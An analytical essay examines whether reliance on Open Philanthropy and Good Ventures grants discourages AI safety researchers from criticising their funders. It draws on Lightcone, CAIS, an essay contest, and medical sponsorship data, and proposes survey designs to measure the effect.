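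Private donors kept Lightcone Infrastructure open. It used $3.1 million in donations in 2025, and in December it sought another $2 million for the following year, expecting to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Habryka criticised Good Ventures more openly than almost anyone, and told Moskovitz that he thought the foundation's grants as a whole were bad for the world. He could say so partly because he had little left to lose, and a director who still hoped for a renewed grant might have been more polite.

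### Critics who kept their grants

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, gave a fuller defence in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He said that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the opportunities it found for many different reasons, such as a lack of staff, a more suitable funder elsewhere, or other priorities that quarter. He added that most of the guesses he had heard about why it refused particular grants were wrong.

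If Muehlhauser is right, some of the grantees' fear is mistaken. A critic who is refused a grant may blame her criticism when the real reason was that the funder was short of staff. But the fear survives because applicants who don't learn the real reason have no evidence to reassure them, however fairly the funder behaves.

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. Its grantees often argued for different policies, and sometimes nearly opposite ones. He thought that AI companies took inadequate precautions and needed substantial regulation, and that grantees criticised them too rarely.

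A colleague later compiled examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising AI companies. The list mistakenly included two journalists at the news site Vox, though Open Philanthropy had not funded their section. Muehlhauser corrected the error when Habryka questioned it. Moskovitz had invested in a leading AI company, but the remaining examples make it hard to believe that grantees have to protect the industry. They are weaker evidence about whether grantees can safely criticise Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

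Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with their critics, but he guessed that Good Ventures was less tolerant and that publicly criticising Moskovitz could make a grant much less likely. Staff did, at least, have to consider the donors' preferences. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. He added that other donors had millions of dollars for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money.

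The argument about pressure can also apply to the funder's own staff. Open Philanthropy relied on Good Ventures for most of the money it directed, so its grantmakers had a reason to avoid repeated disagreements with Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Habryka expected the grantmakers' assessments to be least reliable on subjects where the donors cared about reputation. If he was right, a grantee might be wary of offending a grant investigator who was already trying not to offend the donors.

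None of these accounts documents a case in which Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures ended a grant because the recipient had criticised the funder. The evidence that people fear retaliation is much stronger than the evidence that it happens. Fear alone is enough to keep people quiet, even if the funder never retaliates. In that case, the funder could explain more of its refusals and publish examples of critics whose grants it renewed.

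### Criticism by invitation

Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered prizes for essays that could change the funder's views on how soon AI would match human abilities and how likely people were to lose control of it with catastrophic results. Six winning entries shared $225,000.

Several of the winners argued that Open Philanthropy's worries might be exaggerated. One argued that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years, because interest rates would otherwise be higher. Another estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that an AI system would learn by default to deceive its developers about its aims. A third argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control.

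These arguments concern assumptions central to Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety, much of which would be a mistake if powerful AI were far away and easy to control. A funder that only wanted flattery would not have rewarded such arguments. But a prize does not mean that the judges accepted the conclusion, and Open Philanthropy's spending on AI later grew. The essays may have failed to persuade the funder, or rapid progress in AI may have outweighed them.

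Cremer and Kemp were most concerned with whether one couple's money should have so much influence over the field, and whether people outside the field should help decide which risks to accept. The contest covered neither question. A funder can more easily invite doubts about its forecasts than about its own power, because it can change a forecast without giving up control of its grants.

A contributor to *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* argued that no movement would give "enthusiastic funding" to critics who called it morally corrupt. This seems right, so a shortage of grants for hostile critics is poor evidence of unusual intolerance. Such critics therefore need other sources of money, which are much easier to find in a field with many funders.

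A prize is also weak evidence about pressure on existing grantees. The winner of an essay contest gets a single payment and can go back to another job, whereas the head of a laboratory needs a grant renewed every few years and has staff who would lose their salaries if she misjudged how much criticism the funder would tolerate. Better evidence of tolerance would be organisations that criticised Open Philanthropy's basic strategy and then had their grants renewed on the same terms as others.

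### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has better evidence on how sponsorship relates to what researchers publish. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) brought together 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95 per cent confidence interval |
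|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between a study's results and its conclusions | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 |

These figures imply that if 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. Selection could explain much of this difference. The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests pressure more strongly, because it means sponsored authors more often drew a conclusion their own data did not support. They might have done so to please the company, but sincere enthusiasm for the drug could have the same effect. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality.

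A philanthropy may influence its grantees less than a drug company influences the researchers it funds. Moskovitz and Tuna have no drug to sell. A drug company may also design the trial, hold the data and help write the paper, while a general support grant leaves that work to the recipient.

But a medical researcher who displeases one company can often approach another, or apply to a government body. An AI safety researcher has fewer funders to choose from, so each funder's opinion matters more. Philanthropists can also become attached to a theory, past decisions or their reputations. The 34 per cent difference in medicine therefore can't serve as an estimate of the effect in AI safety, which could be smaller or larger.

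Nobody can simply repeat the Cochrane comparison in AI safety either. Drug trials address similar questions about similar treatments, so reviewers can compare sponsored trials with unsponsored ones. Much AI safety work consists of essays, new methods and policy proposals, and it is often unclear which result the funder would prefer.

### CAIS before and after October 2023

Open Philanthropy, the main funder of CAIS, recommended a year-long exit grant for it in October 2023, which allows a rough comparison of what CAIS's leaders said before and after. If dependence had kept them quiet, they should have become more critical once they had no renewal to lose.

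| Date | Funding position | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy is the main funder | CAIS publishes its statement on extinction risk |
| June 2023 | The same | A CAIS paper on catastrophic risks supports safety regulation and legal liability for AI developers |
| Mid-2023 | The same | Dan Hendrycks denies ever having been an effective altruist |
| February 2024 | Exit grant | The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsors California's SB 1047 |
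| March 2025 | After the exit grant | Hendrycks co-writes a strategy in which countries deter one another from racing to build superintelligence |
| September 2026 | After the exit grant | CAIS's platform AI Frontiers publishes *Suicidal Compassion* |

The harshest attack on effective altruism came well after the exit grant, as the pressure argument predicts. But Hendrycks had publicly distanced himself from the movement while Open Philanthropy was still providing most of his organisation's funding. Dependence had not silenced him on that subject, though he might have said more with other funders.

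SB 1047 is a poor example of previously silenced disagreement coming into the open. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue over serious harm. The CAIS Action Fund, a lobbying body separate from CAIS, was one of the bill's three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help develop and promote a bill. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

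CAIS had supported safety regulation and legal liability before the exit grant. The bill was consistent with that position and with Muehlhauser's belief that AI companies needed substantial regulation. People linked to CAIS had now moved to promoting a particular law, which could have happened because CAIS had become famous or because lawmakers had become interested in AI.

CAIS's circumstances changed in several other ways at about the same time. Hendrycks's advisory posts at xAI and Scale AI could have influenced his opinions or his sense of what it was wise to say. New donors may have had their own preferences. Open Philanthropy may also have left partly because it already disagreed with Hendrycks in private, so the disagreement could have helped cause its departure. Because nobody recorded his private views in 2023, his later criticisms could be new opinions or old ones he had withheld.

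Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by studying a hundred organisations, if they knew what the staff believed as well as what they published. One organisation is too few, especially when a single person does so much of its public speaking.

### How to measure pressure

A better study would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. A university with no funding from Coefficient Giving could run it as follows:

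1. Before the decisions, researchers ask all applicants in confidence how far they disagree with the funder on a list of subjects, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Coefficient gives the researchers its internal scores, so that they can find the applicants close to the line.
3. A year later, the researchers repeat the confidential survey and collect what the applicants have published.
4. Readers who don't know who received money score the published disagreement on the same scale.

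For each group, the researchers then subtract public disagreement from private disagreement:

effect of funding = (private − public) among recipients − (private − public) among those who just missed

The study could distinguish pressure from selection by comparing how much more people disagree with Coefficient in private than in public. Suppose recipients average 5 points of disagreement in private and 2 in public, while those who just missed funding average 5 and 4. The gaps are 3 and 1, so funding appears to suppress 2 points of public disagreement. If Coefficient had merely picked people who agreed with it, recipients would score lower in both settings, but their gap need not be larger.

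Comparing grantees with rejected applicants would probably underestimate the pressure to keep quiet, because many rejected applicants hope to apply again and have their own reasons to be careful. Researchers could partly correct for this by also studying people who had left the field. They could also study organisations in the subjects that Good Ventures dropped in 2024. The foundation dropped whole subjects, so its view of any one recipient should have mattered less than in the exit from CAIS. Anger at losing funding could still make former grantees more critical.

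A cheaper survey could estimate how many people have withheld criticism of a funder, without asking anyone to admit it. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements and report only how many were true of them. The other half would do the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "In the past year I withheld criticism of a funder." If the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.3, presumably about 30 per cent of the second group had withheld criticism.

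The field's small size would make this estimate imprecise. If half of the roughly 1,100 people counted in 2025 replied, each group would have about 275 members. If answers typically varied by one statement either way, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so with a result of 30 per cent, the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 47. That would still distinguish a widespread habit from a rare one. Coefficient could help by funding the survey through a university and agreeing in advance to publish the result, but it could not run the survey itself, because the people most afraid of Coefficient would be the least likely to reply.
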